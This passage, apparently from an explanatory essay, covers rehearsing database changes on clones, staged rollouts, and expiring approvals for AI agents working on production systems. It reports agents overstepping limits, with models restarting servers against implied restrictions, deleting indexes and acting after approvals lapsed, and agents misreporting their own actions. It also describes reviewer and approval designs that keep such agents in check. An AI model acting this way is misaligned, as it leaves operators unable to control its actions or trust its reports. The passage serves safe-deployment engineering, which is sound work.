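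A mismatch reveals an error in the model before anyone relies on it for a change. If the two match, that is good evidence that the model represents today's network accurately, but the engineers want to know how the network will behave after a change. Repeating the comparison daily helps because Azure makes thousands of changes a day, so each comparison tests the model on new configurations.

ByteDance would like to do something similar with Crescent. Gao and colleagues hadn't yet measured how closely Crescent matches production, because links on the real network constantly go up and down and the routes keep changing.

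The shop's engineers could apply the same idea by running each of their last ten migrations on a clone of production from just before that migration, then comparing the results with what happened on production. If a script that takes 12 minutes on production usually takes 4 on the clone, they have a rough correction for Monday's timings. They could also run the same read-only queries on both systems and compare the answers and the time taken. These comparisons are safe because they don't change production.

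### Whether staging proves anything

Some engineers respond to cases like these by saying that staging proves nothing. An outage at OpenAI seems to support them.

According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), engineers installed a new monitoring service on a staging cluster (a group of machines that work together) on 10 December 2024 and found no problems. The next day they installed it everywhere, and all of OpenAI's services failed for hours. The service made every machine send expensive requests to its cluster's control software, and the cost of each request grew with the size of the cluster. If the cost grows in proportion, the total load on a cluster of n machines is

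n machines × a cost proportional to n = a load proportional to n²

A cluster with 100 times as many machines would have 10,000 times the load. The control software handled the load in staging but failed in the largest clusters. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) calls this kind of overload extremely common and cites earlier examples at Cloudflare, Rogers and Slack.

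The outage shows that a successful rehearsal can't confirm that a change is safe when size matters and the clone and production differ in size. For that, the clone has to match production in every respect that affects the outcome. A rehearsal can still show that a change will fail, as long as production shares whatever caused the failure on the clone. If V043 fails on the clone because an old order has no region, and production has the same order, the script will fail there too, even though the clone has no customers or standby.

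The engineers have to find the cause of a failure, because some failures happen only in the clone. Stripe's lower sandbox limit can cause one. Gao and colleagues found another in an emulated switch with many ports, where one process kept crashing and filled the host's memory with error logs.

A pass is also worth something if the rehearsal could have caught the problem. Let h be the share of proposed changes that would do harm, and c the share of harmful changes that fail on the clone. If safe changes always pass, then

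P(harmful, given that it passed) = h(1 − c) / (h(1 − c) + 1 − h)

Suppose 10% of changes are harmful. If the clone catches 80% of them, only about 2% of the changes that pass are harmful. If it catches none, the figure stays at 10%. The fraction caught, c, differs for each kind of problem. It may be close to 1 for a misspelled table name and close to 0 for a lock queue on a clone that nobody else is using. A clean rehearsal on staging is therefore strong evidence against some kinds of problem and little or no evidence against others.

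### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, engineers apply a change to a small part of production, watch the effects, and then extend it. The first stage has real customers, real partners and production's own hardware, which the clone lacked. If something goes wrong, it affects only a few people. For the shop, it could look like this:

| Change | First stage | What it tests that the clone couldn't |
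|---|---|---|
| New order program | One of ten servers | Real customers' requests, with old and new versions side by side |
| Step 3, filling in regions | 10,000 orders, then larger batches | Delays for customers, and how far the standby falls behind |
| Step 6, emailing the credits | Ten customers | Whether real mail servers deliver the messages and the voucher codes work |

To fill the column in batches, the engineers have to add a range of order numbers to V042. They should review the new version and rehearse it on a clone, like any other change. The script still fills only empty regions, so they can stop after any batch and continue later.

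Steps 2 and 4 can't be divided this way, because a table either has a column or doesn't. The best protection for those steps is the lock timeout and adding the rule without an immediate scan.

A staged rollout also relies on an inference from one part of production to the rest. If OpenAI had started with its small clusters, they would probably have kept working, since the trouble occurred only in clusters above a certain size. An early stage should therefore include at least one large cluster, even though a failure there affects more people.

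The engineers also have to measure the right things. Before the rollout, OpenAI had checked how much processing power and memory the new service would need, but not how much load it would put on the control software. During the rollout, OpenAI monitored its services but paid too little attention to the clusters.

Each stage has to last longer than the problem takes to appear. OpenAI's programs found each other through DNS, which depended on the control software. Each machine kept a temporary copy of the DNS records, so programs kept working after the control software failed, until the copies expired over the next 20 minutes. The rollout to all clusters took 29 minutes, from 2:51 to 3:20 in the afternoon. The first alerts came at 3:13, when it was nearly finished. Engineers identified the cause by 3:16, but removing the new service required the overloaded control software, and the last cluster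 recovered at 7:38.

OpenAI promised to introduce all later infrastructure changes in stages and to monitor the clusters as well as the services. It also planned to deliberately release bad changes to test whether its systems detect and reverse them.

Some effects take too long to appear during any stage of reasonable length. If the shop dropped the index used by the accountants' monthly report, the first complaint might not come for four weeks. The engineers are better off checking the standby's index usage counts before they make the change.

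## How many mistakes rehearsals have caught

A successful rehearsal is worth more when c, the share of harmful changes that fail on the clone, is larger. Three sets of experiments come close to measuring c. The Rutgers group that developed promotion studied human operators in 2004 and database administrators in 2006, and PostgresAI's November 2026 benchmark covers language models.

### Forty-two mistakes on an auction site

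Nagaraja and colleagues built an auction site with two web servers, five application servers and a database. Software simulated customers by sending 200 requests a second. The operators were 21 volunteers: 14 graduate students, 5 professional programmers and 2 members of the department's technical staff. They had written instructions, a diagram of the system and a live display of how many requests it was handling. Their command window recorded everything they typed and every response.

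| Task | Runs | A mistake that operators made |
|---|---|---|
| Add an application server | 14 | Left the new server's name out of one line of a file, so it ran but never received a request |
| Move the database to a faster machine | 8 | Didn't give the application servers permission to use the new database |
| Upgrade a web server | 5 | Let the new version read its pages from the old version's folder |
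| Repair a misconfigured web server | 8 | Followed a misleading log message and edited files all over the system |
| Repair application servers that hang | 4 | Restarted the database for no reason |
| Find a faulty disk | 4 | Blamed the network |

In these 43 runs, the volunteers made 42 mistakes, including 24 wrong configurations and 14 faulty restarts. Nineteen immediately reduced the number of requests the site could handle. Of the 14 people who added a server, only two did so without a mistake, and five shut down both web servers at once, which took the site offline. Experts also made many mistakes, though they were assigned most of the hardest tasks.

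The group's remedy was promotion, with the component first tested in an isolated part of production's network. Software on the live servers copied each request and its reply and gave the pair a number, so that the test could match the component's answer with the right one. The requests could reach the component in two ways:

- Recorded requests come from an earlier period. They can include cases known to be difficult, and they are available even when the site is quiet.
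- Mirrored requests go to the live server and the component at the same moment. They suit a site whose data have changed so much that old recordings no longer fit.

In both cases, the component starts with a copy of the live server's customer session data, since the right answer to a request can depend on what the customer did before. Copying every request took up an extra 24% to 39% of a web server's processor capacity, or about half that when only some were copied.

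A new application server can work correctly even if a web server's list doesn't include it yet. To catch this, the operator moves the web servers into the isolated area one at a time and tests each one with the new server.

### The 14 that escaped

To measure how many mistakes this would catch, Nagaraja and colleagues turned the recorded commands into scripts and ran them again with the tests in place. They could reproduce 40 of the 42 mistakes. Some were latent, meaning they do no harm until something else happens.

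| | Immediate effect | Latent |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in the scripts | 29 | 11 |
| Caught by testing one component | 22 | 0 |
| Caught by also testing components in pairs | 22 | 4 |

Recorded and mirrored requests did equally well. The paper's main result, 28 of 42 mistakes caught (66%), includes the two that the group couldn't reproduce. The group assumed the tests would have caught these two because they resembled mistakes that the tests did catch.

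Of the 14 mistakes that escaped, therefore, 7 had an immediate effect and 7 were latent. They include unnecessary restarts and hardware replacements. An unnecessary restart does harm by interrupting the database, but the database gives correct answers afterwards, so comparing its answers does not reveal the mistake.

All four latent mistakes that the tests caught involved web servers that hadn't been configured to use a new application server. The tests must therefore have missed the upgraded web server that read its pages from the old folder, which would answer every request correctly until someone deleted that folder. They must also have missed the mistake of an operator who accidentally write-protected the database's files. The database already had the files open, so nothing would go wrong until its next restart.

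The group had already seen these mistakes when it proposed the method, so the result may overstate how well the method works. A smaller trial avoids that problem. Seven students carried out eight tasks with the tests available and made nine new mistakes, of which the tests caught six. Two of the three missed mistakes were latent. The third left a web server's folder of static pages empty, which the tests missed because the prototype compared only pages that the site generates on request.

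Operators also couldn't always fix the mistakes that were caught. One student spent 35 minutes trying to configure an upgraded web server, failed the test several times and gave up. Even so, customers never reached the broken server.

### Offline testing and undo

The 66% applies to components that go straight from the test into service. The shop's procedure is closer to what Nagaraja and colleagues call offline testing, in which operators try a change on a separate copy and then repeat it on the live system. They estimate that offline testing would have dealt with only 17 of the 42 mistakes, or 40%.

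The researchers reached this number by going through the list of mistakes, without running an experiment. They assumed that an operator who discovers a simple mistake on the copy, such as starting the wrong version of a program, won't repeat it on the live system. They didn't assume this for mistakes in the files that connect components, because the operator has to edit those files again on the live system.

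For the shop, 40% is probably too pessimistic. The replay software applies the reviewed scripts in full and unchanged, which should prevent some of the 11 mistakes that separate the two figures. But it can introduce other mistakes, because someone still has to supply production's own addresses, identifiers and secrets.

The paper also considers undo. With undo alone, customers would still have experienced every mistake that had an immediate effect. But in the isolated area, an operator whose change failed its test could use undo to return to a clean state, which might have helped the student with the web server.

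### What database administrators reported

Two years later, Oliveira and colleagues surveyed 51 database administrators with at least two years of experience, recruited through a mailing list and online discussion groups. Of these, 84% tested their changes in an environment that differed from production, for example one with fewer or weaker machines. The test environments usually held only a fraction of production's data. Three administrators kept their test copy on the production machines, where a test can disturb anything the two share, such as the disks. Two said they didn't test some changes.

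Deployment problems occur when a change doesn't work correctly in production, even though it may have passed its tests. The 10 of 51 administrators who listed these among their most frequent problems estimated that they happened about once a month. One cause was that administrators accidentally carried over changes they had made only for testing. Replaying an agent's trace carries the same risk if nobody removes the agent's experiments from it first. Across all categories, administrators' own mistakes contributed to roughly 80% of the problems they reported.

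The respondents estimated these frequencies twenty years ago, from memory. Migration tools now automate much of the work that went wrong for them. The survey is better evidence of why deployments fail than of how often they fail today.

### Testing a change that is meant to alter the answers

When a change to a database's structure is meant to alter its answers, Oliveira and colleagues check the new structure against a short description of the intended change, a method they call model-based validation. For script V041, which adds the region column and the list of cities, it would work like this:

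1. An engineer declares the intended change: add a column "region" to the table "orders", and add a table "city_regions".
2. Software reads the database's structure.
3. The agent makes the change, with whatever commands it needs.
4. Software reads the structure again and checks that

   structure afterwards = structure before + the declared additions

5. The order program then receives recorded requests. The software ignores the content of its replies, which may rightly have changed, and looks only for fatal database errors.

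The declaration can be much shorter than the work it describes. In some databases, adding a column between two others means exporting the table's data, deleting the table, recreating it with the new column, reloading the data and rebuilding the indexes. Each of these steps can go wrong, but the declaration is a single line that is the same for every brand of database.

This check suits agents well because it tests the resulting structure, regardless of how the agent produced it. If the shop's agent created a scratch table while experimenting and left it behind, the check would fail because the table was undeclared. The declaration has to come from the engineers' request, because an agent that wrote it after finishing might list the scratch table as intended.

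The prototype could handle only four kinds of change: adding or removing a table, and adding or removing a column. It could not express the rule in step 3, that each order's region must match its delivery address, so the shop would have to write that check itself.

### Twenty-three injected mistakes

To test the whole system, Oliveira and colleagues wrote scripts that each performed an administrator's task with one mistake. They based the mistakes on the survey and on database manuals. Validation caught 19 of the 23 mistakes.

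| Kind of problem | Injected | Caught | What escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 4 | 4 | |
| Performance | 2 | 1 | Too little memory for the database's cache |
| Structure | 6 | 5 | A column too small for its data |
| Access rights | 2 | 1 | Rights that a user shouldn't have |
| Disk space | 1 | 1 | |
| General maintenance | 6 | 5 | Deleted log files |
| Data | 2 | 2 | |

The prototype missed the column mistake because it compared the names of columns but not their sizes, a check that would be easy to add. It missed the cache mistake because of a badly chosen limit. Reducing the cache's memory from 256 megabytes to 40 slowed 7 of 10,000 requests by more than 1.5 seconds each, but the prototype raised an alarm only when a request took at least 60 seconds longer than before. That limit is still low enough to catch a missing index, which slowed 13 requests by an average of 32 minutes.

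Better settings wouldn't have caught the other two mistakes. A user with too many rights can still do everything they are supposed to do, so every recorded request succeeds. The database also ran normally without the deleted log files, and administrators usually discover a loss like that when they need the files.

The researchers chose which mistakes to inject and how many of each, so the result of 19 in 23 shows which kinds their system can detect. It doesn't predict what share the system would catch of the mistakes people or agents make in practice.

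### Models acting alone on live databases

Most benchmarks for coding agents apply the agent's change in a container, run some tests and report pass or fail. PostgresAI's benchmark instead uses running PostgreSQL clusters, each with a primary and a standby. Frontier models acting alone in the benchmark broke live clusters 13 times, even though the best models, when asked directly, recommend lock timeouts and ways to add a rule without an immediate scan.

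Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the highest score, but in all five attempts at one task, it violated a restriction against restarting the server. The task didn't state this restriction outright, but the circumstances implied it. Three attempts broke the live primary. The other two stopped during rehearsal, only because the results exceeded a limit the model had set for the period after the change.

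The model failed in all five attempts, so running it again or asking it to check its own work probably would not have helped much. A restriction like this one is easy to enforce once someone writes it down. The shop could set its replay software to refuse any command that restarts a server unless an engineer has specifically allowed it.

*DiagDBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents diagnose and repair databases, provides some independent evidence that current models have difficulty with busy databases. In one case study, a long-running transaction held up other work on a PostgreSQL database of films. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra inspected the locks, cleaned up queries and sessions, and refreshed the database's statistics, but after ten rounds it had achieved only modest improvements. This is a single case and involved no clone.

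### Analyst, Actor and Auditor

PostgresAI proposes dividing the work among three roles, which it calls AAA:

- The Analyst is a model that investigates a problem, drafts a change request and tries it out on a clone. It can't write to production.
- The Actor is ordinary software without a model. It runs each step on the clone and is the only part of the system that can change production, where it applies only approved steps.
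- The Auditor is a second model, independent of the Analyst. It reads the request together with measurements from the clone, and then approves the change, rejects it or sends it back.

In the shop, the agent that prepared Monday's change is the Analyst and the replay software is the Actor. The engineers do the Auditor's job.

The Actor automatically blocks a change, before any model reviews it, if a step on the clone makes queries fail, gets stuck behind a lock or halts the standby. This check doesn't use a model, and the Analyst can't persuade the Actor to ignore a failed result. The check requires a clone with two servers and other queries running on it.

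The automatic check misses mistakes whose effects it doesn't measure, so it didn't catch Grok 4.7's deletion of indexes that only the standby used.

### What a reviewing model adds

An Auditor can recognise a dangerous command even if the command caused no trouble on the clone, but it can also mistake a harmless command for a dangerous one. For most of the models PostgresAI tried as reviewers, results from the clone helped by clearing up these false alarms.

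Two models misjudged the same kind of evidence in opposite ways. GLM-5.3 relied too much on the fast test that led it to approve a rule against empty values. Claude Haiku 5.5 mistook ordinary fluctuations in the clone's measurements for signs of trouble and blocked almost everything.

GLM-5.3's error is more worrying for the shop because step 4 adds the same type of rule. One possible remedy is to have the reviewer list a change's dangers before seeing any results, then ask whether this clone could have revealed each one. Showing the table's size on both systems next to the running time would also help. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it might help to add measurements from the same clone without the change, so the reviewer knows how much the measurements normally vary.

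### Twelve of thirteen harms

PostgresAI estimated the effect of the whole arrangement by taking the changes models had made to the primary while acting alone and putting them through the clone check and an Auditor.

| | Blocked | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes | 12 | 1 |
| Safe or unclassified changes | 1 | 377 |

Before the checks, 13 of 391 changes (3.3%) were harmful. Of the 378 approved changes, one (0.3%) was harmful, assuming that none of the unclassified changes were. The low number of false alarms is at least as encouraging as the 12 blocked harmful changes, because engineers soon learn to ignore a reviewer that often objects without cause.

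PostgresAI describes the result as retrospective and in-sample, which makes it less certain than it looks. It is retrospective because the models had made these changes earlier, without AAA. In real use, an Analyst would revise a request that came back, and the revision might be better or might hide the problem more effectively. The result is in-sample because the developers measured AAA on cases they already had, so it may do worse on new ones.

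Thirteen harms is also a very small sample. If they were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval for 12 in 13 would run from about 64% to 99.8%. The benchmark repeats its tasks, and one model can make the same mistake each time, so the true uncertainty is larger.

PostgresAI also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Its *Zero drama Postgres* advertises a service that rehearses every change on a full copy of the customer's data. The numbers are still worth considering, but a repetition by someone who doesn't sell clones would carry more weight. For its own customers, PostgresAI describes a more cautious arrangement than AAA. Its software prepares each change, and a person reviews and approves it.

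### What escaped in all three studies

Averaging the three success rates would be misleading. The 28 of 42 are mistakes that volunteers happened to make, the 19 of 23 are mistakes that researchers wrote, and the 12 of 13 are harms that had already occurred on a live database. The mistakes that escaped are easier to compare, because similar ones turn up in work done twenty years apart:

| Why the test missed it | Operators, 2004 | Database administrators, 2006 | Models, 2026 |
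|---|---|---|---|
| The system works normally until something else happens | Pages in the old version's folder | Excessive rights, deleted log files | |
| The harm lies in carrying out the step | Unnecessary restarts | | Restarts that the task ruled out |
| Nobody measured the part that suffered | An empty folder of fixed pages | A column's size | Indexes that only the standby used |
| The limit or the clone was too forgiving | Partly corrupted pages | A smaller cache | A rule that passed quickly on a compact table |

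The corrupted pages come from an extra test in the 2004 study, in which the software accepted any page that differed only slightly from the original. Each entry in the last column got past one safeguard, such as the automatic check or a single reviewer, but the complete AAA arrangement might have stopped it.

More realistic traffic on the clone, combined with measurements on every server and stricter limits, would help catch the mistakes in the bottom two rows. The traffic would not reveal those in the top row, because the system still gives every customer the right answer. Finding them requires comparing lists of access rights, file locations and backups from before and after the change. For the second row, a reviewer has to read the commands and work out what each one interrupts while it runs.

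The shop's first step could easily contain a mistake from the top row. Suppose the agent has trouble connecting the order program to the new bucket and solves it by letting every program in the company's account read the files. Monday's tests and Wednesday's checks on production all pass, because the order program can reach the bucket. To find the mistake, the engineers need a test that attempts something that should be refused, such as opening a file with an account that should not have access to it.

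## What an approval covers and when it lapses

The shop's engineers approve the credit emails after seeing a list of 312 customers. By the time the replay reaches that step, 317 customers qualify, 303 from the list and 14 new ones. Whether the approval covers all 317 emails depends on what the engineers agreed to.

### Commands, difference or goal

| What the engineers approved | Does it cover all 317? | Weakness |
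|---|---|---|
| The exact commands, with a recorded list of names | No | 9 people on the list no longer qualify |
| The exact commands, with a recorded query | Yes | Nobody has looked at the 14 new names |
| The resulting difference: one 5-euro voucher for each of these 312 customers | No | Read strictly, it doesn't cover the 303 either |
| The goal: compensate everyone whose address the shop can't resolve | Yes | It would also cover 30,000 people if the city list failed to load |

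Approving "the commands" is ambiguous. A script with a fixed list of recipients and a script that queries for them produce the same 312 stored emails on the clone, but the query may return different recipients in production.

Payment rules tie an approval to the changes that result. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the UK copy of an EU rule, requires the code that confirms a batch of payments to be specific to the total amount and the payees. By that standard the shop needs a new approval, because the total has risen from 1,560 to 1,585 euros and the names have changed.

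Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, apply a similar idea to agents. In their example, a company approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The agent's command does this and reports success, but an automatic rule in the database also adds a notification that nobody approved. Their system, EffectMatch, holds the transaction open and compares the actual changes, E, with the approved changes, A:

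- If E is complete and E = A, it commits the transaction.
- If E is complete and E ≠ A, it rolls everything back.
- If it can't establish that E is complete, the result is indeterminate, and the work that depends on it doesn't start.

In tests on 206 business tasks, EffectMatch let every correct run through and blocked every incorrect commit. The agent must not write A itself, just as it must not write the declared change in model-based validation.

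Strict equality works better for an invoice than for the shop. It would reject 303 emails because the engineers approved 312. If it counted rows, it would also reject script V042, because production has gained orders since Monday. The shop's approval therefore has to specify which differences are allowed. For the emails, that could be "these 312 customers, minus any whose address the shop can now resolve". For V042, it could be "only the region column changes, and only where it was empty". The goal is too loose to serve as permission, but it gives the agent a reason to prepare a second request for the 14 new customers.

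### Tying the approval to the rehearsal

An approval for the emails might look like this:

```
change:      58, step 6
actions:     hash of the script, the message and the 312 customer numbers
clone:       snapshot taken Monday, 09:00
conditions:  address still unresolved; no earlier credit for this customer
variation:   fewer recipients, never more
uses:        one credit per customer
expires:     Thursday, 12:00
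```

A cryptographic hash is a checksum that is hard to forge, because nobody can feasibly write a different text with the same hash. The replay software recomputes the hash just before it runs the step and refuses to continue if the result differs from the approved hash. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) ties an authorisation to the hash of a whole plan. This needs a canonical encoding, meaning one fixed way of writing the plan down, because otherwise listing the same 312 customers in a different order would change the hash.

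The hash also has to cover whatever the commands load. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products. In 12 cases, the product ran something the approval had never covered, such as arguments that the approval screen left out. In the other 5, the approval stayed valid after a later change, such as an edit to a script that the approved command runs. So for V041, the shop should hash the list of cities along with the script. The new bucket's identifier doesn't exist yet, so the shop hashes the placeholder's name and any production values it already knows.

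The snapshot's identity shows which copy the evidence came from and how old it is. It belongs in the same record as the hash, because separate checks can combine parts of different approvals. Suppose the engineers approve list A, approve a corrected list B, and then withdraw their approval of B. List B is still the newest, and the approval of A is still valid. Software that checks separately for a valid approval and for the newest list would send B, even though its approval was withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro's design avoids this by requiring one complete approval whose parts all refer to the same request.

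Making each approval single-use prevents anyone from using an old one to run the same actions again. EffectMatch marks an approval as used before the first write, so it can't be reused after a crash. That is safe, but if the shop's program crashed after sending 180 emails, the remaining emails would have no valid approval. Allowing one use per customer solves this, provided the shop keeps its table of sent emails.

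An expiry time ends an approval even if nobody wrote down the condition that should have ended it. The other fields are still necessary because an approval can outlast its task, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out. If expiry times are very short, people who have to approve the same thing repeatedly get tired and start granting broad permissions.

Code review tools already handle approvals given before the surrounding code changed. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) describes a setting that cancels an approval if the version a change builds on has changed since the review. In Gerrit, another review tool, teams write a condition that decides whether an approval carries over to a new version. OpenDev's *Support copying of approvals on trivial rebase* describes carrying it over when the edit is identical and only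 the underlying code has changed, and warns that a bad result may slip through. A replay after two days of drift is much the same, since the scripts are identical but the database has changed. Like an epoch guard, GitHub's stricter setting would be too crude for a busy database, so the shop is better off writing conditions like Gerrit's.

### What the reviewer needs beyond "passed"

An agent's own summary is weak evidence of what it did. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, classified 6,623 failures that users had described on Reddit, and 10.3% involved an agent misreporting its own actions. One agent said it had updated 15 files, but in one of them the new function was never called. The reviewer should therefore see material that ordinary software took from the trace and the clone:

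- the commands that will run on production, with every difference from those that ran on the clone;
- the full resulting difference, including leftover tables, new access rights and the total cost;
- the checks that ran, those that didn't, and the kinds of failure this clone could not have shown;
- the size of each affected table on both systems, next to the running time, since a fast test on a small table misled one of PostgresAI's reviewing models;
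- the steps that nobody can undo;
- the conditions that the replay will check, and what happens if each one fails;
- the age of the snapshot.

For the emails, the reviewer also needs to see the recipients' names, or at least a sample of them and a count by region. A hash can tie an approval to an exact list of any length, but an engineer who saw only the hash and the total would have approved the number of emails without knowing who would receive them.

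### "Approved Too Late"

In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) measured how quickly a correct approval becomes wrong in systems that adjust themselves. A controller observes the system and proposes an action, and a language model approves or rejects it. The system keeps changing while the model decides, so the action may no longer be acceptable when it takes effect.

They used five simulators: a wireless sensor network, a tool that tunes cloud resources, an online marketplace that repairs itself, an object-detection service and a job dispatcher. In each one, they took a proposed action and asked a fixed rule whether it was acceptable. In the sensor network, for example, the rule was that packet loss must not exceed 10%. They then applied the same rule to the same action in the state recorded K steps later. This gave three measures:

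- Verdict change is the share of all proposed actions for which the rule's answer differed in either direction. At K = 8, it ranged from 5.3% for the job dispatcher to 48.4% for the sensor network.
- Approval expiry counts only actions that were acceptable at first, and gives the share that had become unacceptable. It ranged from 3.4% to 24.7%.
- Use-time invalidity is the share of a language model's own approvals that were wrong when the action took effect. For four models judging the sensor network, it ranged from 11.5% to 36.8%. Some of these approvals may already have been wrong when the model gave them, because this measure doesn't separate early mistakes from later changes. The models were also small or old, including Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-4o mini.

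Age accounted for surprisingly little of the change in verdicts. In the sensor network, about 48% of verdicts had changed after one step, and that share barely rose afterwards. In the marketplace, the share rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight.

Shraga and colleagues therefore estimate a separate lifetime for each approval:

lifetime in steps = distance to the limit ÷ recent change per step

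If packet loss is 6%, the limit is 10% and the figure has been moving by about 1 percentage point per step, the approval lasts four steps. If the action would take effect after eight, the system uses a fallback instead. They call this the Freshness-Bounded Shield. At K = 8, it had the following effect on approval expiry:

| Simulated system | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor network | 24.0% | 0% |
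| Cloud tuning | 24.7% | 0% |
| Marketplace | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| Object detection | 6.8% | 0% |
| Job dispatch | 3.4% | 0.6% |

A method that rejects every approval can also reach 0%, so the shield's effect on performance matters too. This was checked only in the sensor network, where the shield matched the unprotected system's average score of −960. Rejecting every approval beyond a fixed age lowered the score to −1,200. The shield can still miss a sudden jump, because it extrapolates from recent changes. The approvals in this test came from the fixed rule, so nobody has yet tested the shield with a language model's approvals.

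### From eight steps to two days

These percentages don't carry over to human approval, because the length of a step differs between simulators. If a system acts every quarter of a second, eight steps last two seconds, while the shop's two days would be almost 700,000 steps.

The basic problem carries over, since it affects any approver who takes time to decide. So does the advice that every approval should state what it was based on, when it lapses and what happens then. The lifetime formula is harder to reuse because it works only for a quantity with a limit. Suppose the shop has a budget of 1,600 euros for credits. On Monday the total is 40 euros below the limit, and it rises by 12.50 euros a day, which gives the approval a lifetime of 3.2 days. But the list of names has been wrong since the first customer corrected an address, so the shop needs individual conditions for the list and anything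 else without a limit.

Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, simulated a person's delay more directly. Several transfers drew on the same team budget, and some waited one second for approval. When the software checked the budget again after approval, no team overspent, but every waiting transfer failed because another transfer had already spent the money. When the software reserved the money at the time of the request, every approved transfer went through, and other teams' transfers continued during the wait.

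The researchers deliberately included competitors, so real losses would be lower. Reservations would still help the shop with anything that can run out, such as the credit budget. They can't help with the addresses, because the shop can't block customers' address corrections for two days.

### LegalZoom's separate proposer and approver

The legal services company LegalZoom uses a fresh check in production. Its *Earning the Right to Act* describes an agent that diagnoses faulty customer records. The agent has a tool for proposing a change but none for making one. Its proposal appears in a chat thread with buttons to approve or reject it. An approval counts only if a member of an authorised group gives it in that thread. In the stricter version, the approver must be a different person from the proposer.

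After the approval, the company's own software reads the record again and rejects the change if the values differ from the expected values in the proposal. *Faramesh* (2026) similarly proposes that a person's approval should only update the recorded state, and that the software should then evaluate the action again.

LegalZoom accepts the delay as part of changing production data, but treats the two-person rule as adjustable because on-call teams are small. It gives no figures on how often the second read catches a problem. The data could also change in the brief gap between that read and the write, which a check inside the write itself would prevent.

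### When the replay departs from the recording

Suppose the count before step 4 shows 40 orders without a region because one copy of the old order program is still running. The replay could handle this in several ways.

Stopping does little harm here because the column can stay partly empty for days. If V043 had already run, stopping would be a poor choice because the database would be rejecting every order from the old program.

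Undoing the completed steps would mean deleting the column and 40 million correct values, which is worthwhile only if the half-finished state does harm. Some steps can't be undone, and the shop could only compensate for their effects.

It is reasonable to continue with independent steps such as the webhook, which has nothing to do with regions. The software should use the facts that each step relied on to determine which steps depend on others. An indeterminate result counts as a failure for this purpose, so if the reply to a payment request is lost, any step that needs the payment has to wait.

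Finally, the agent could replan. It might stop the old program and fill in the 40 regions. The new plan would probably be correct, but nobody has approved it.

The engineers can choose among the first three in advance and record the choice in each step's approval. The default is to stop.

### Replanning on production

The case for replanning is that production contains information the clone lacked, and a fixed script can't use it. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) gives an example from Microsoft's Azure networks. A firmware update changed the format of a command's output, which broke an automated procedure that read it. The system switched to a version in which a language model interprets the output, and switched back after a run of successes. Without the model, an engineer would have had to repair the procedure before it could work again. Waiting for a person also does harm when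 a half-finished change is turning customers away.

The argument against letting an agent make a new plan is that doing so discards both the rehearsal and the review. Agents also depart from plans that people have agreed to. Such departures make up 11.5% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues classified, although their source, Reddit posts, can't show how often this happens. The broader group of complaints about ignored instructions and plans fell from 31% of reports to 21% between January 2025 and June 2026. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs by coding agents and found that they did not reliably follow a written plan. GPT-5 mini, for instance, usually skipped the step of reproducing the bug. Reminders every few steps reduced the violations. The models tested were older or small, so current ones probably comply more often.

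Santos-Grueiro tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The instructions permitted a change only while its approval was valid, and the approval or one of its conditions lapsed during the task. When nothing alerted them to the lapse, all five models usually finished the task anyway, in some cases because they had no way to find out. When they were notified in time, three of them almost never did so. When a protected service refused a release to production, the same three usually published to a test environment instead, as their instructions allowed.

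Current models therefore respond well when a clear refusal comes with a permitted alternative. This is a reason to approve alternatives in advance, such as "if the lock request times out five times, try again at 3:00", but it doesn't show that an agent would choose a safe alternative by itself.

Fast cloning further weakens the case for replanning on production. A fresh clone of production in its halfway state takes seconds to create, and the agent can replan there, so the slow part is the review. In an emergency, an engineer could approve the agent's proposed commands one at a time. LegalZoom is stricter and gives its incident agent no way to request writes.

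Not every departure requires starting again:

| What has changed | New rehearsal? | New approval? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 customers no longer qualify | No | No, the approval allows fewer recipients |
| 14 more customers qualify | No, the script is the same | Yes, for those 14 |
| The approval has expired, but every condition holds | Only if the clone no longer matches in a way that matters | Yes |
| A colleague has altered the orders table | Yes | Yes, unless the written conditions allow for the alteration |
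| Someone has edited a script | Yes | Yes |
| The rest of the replay needs different steps | Yes, on a clone of the halfway state | Yes |

### A fixed program or an agent

The remaining choice is what carries out the approved steps. One option is a deterministic executor, an ordinary program that always does the same thing with the same input. *PlanCompiler* (2026) describes a pure version, in which a language model writes a plan once, and software turns it into a program that runs without calling the model again. If the program fails, it isn't repaired.

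Structure seems to make results more repeatable. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (2026) compared agents following written instructions with workflows compiled from such instructions. The compiled workflows succeeded in 72% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, and the agents following written instructions succeeded in 28% to 60%.

Restricting an agent to a fixed sequence of steps is less reliable than removing the agent. In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026), agents had to follow set stages with one permitted tool at each. This made runs more reproducible in one of four combinations of model and task, made them less reproducible in two, and had no detectable effect in the fourth.

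Malik's system gradually moves work from agents to fixed programs. A partly fixed version replaces a procedure after at least 10 successful agent runs, 90% of them with the same sequence of actions. After 50 more successes and a human review, the procedure runs without the model. Over eight months, fully fixed procedures grew from none to about 45% of all runs. These figures come from one company's network, where the same incidents keep recurring. The shop will add its region column only once, so it can't build up such a record and has to rely on the rehearsal and the review.

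A fixed program can't do anything that nobody approved, but it will repeat an approved mistake. If the guard on the emails were missing, it would send credits to the 9 customers who no longer qualify, whereas an agent might notice that their addresses now match a region. The shop can still have an agent watch for such problems by giving it read access to production during the replay and a button that pauses the replay. The worst a mistaken agent could then do to the replay is delay it.
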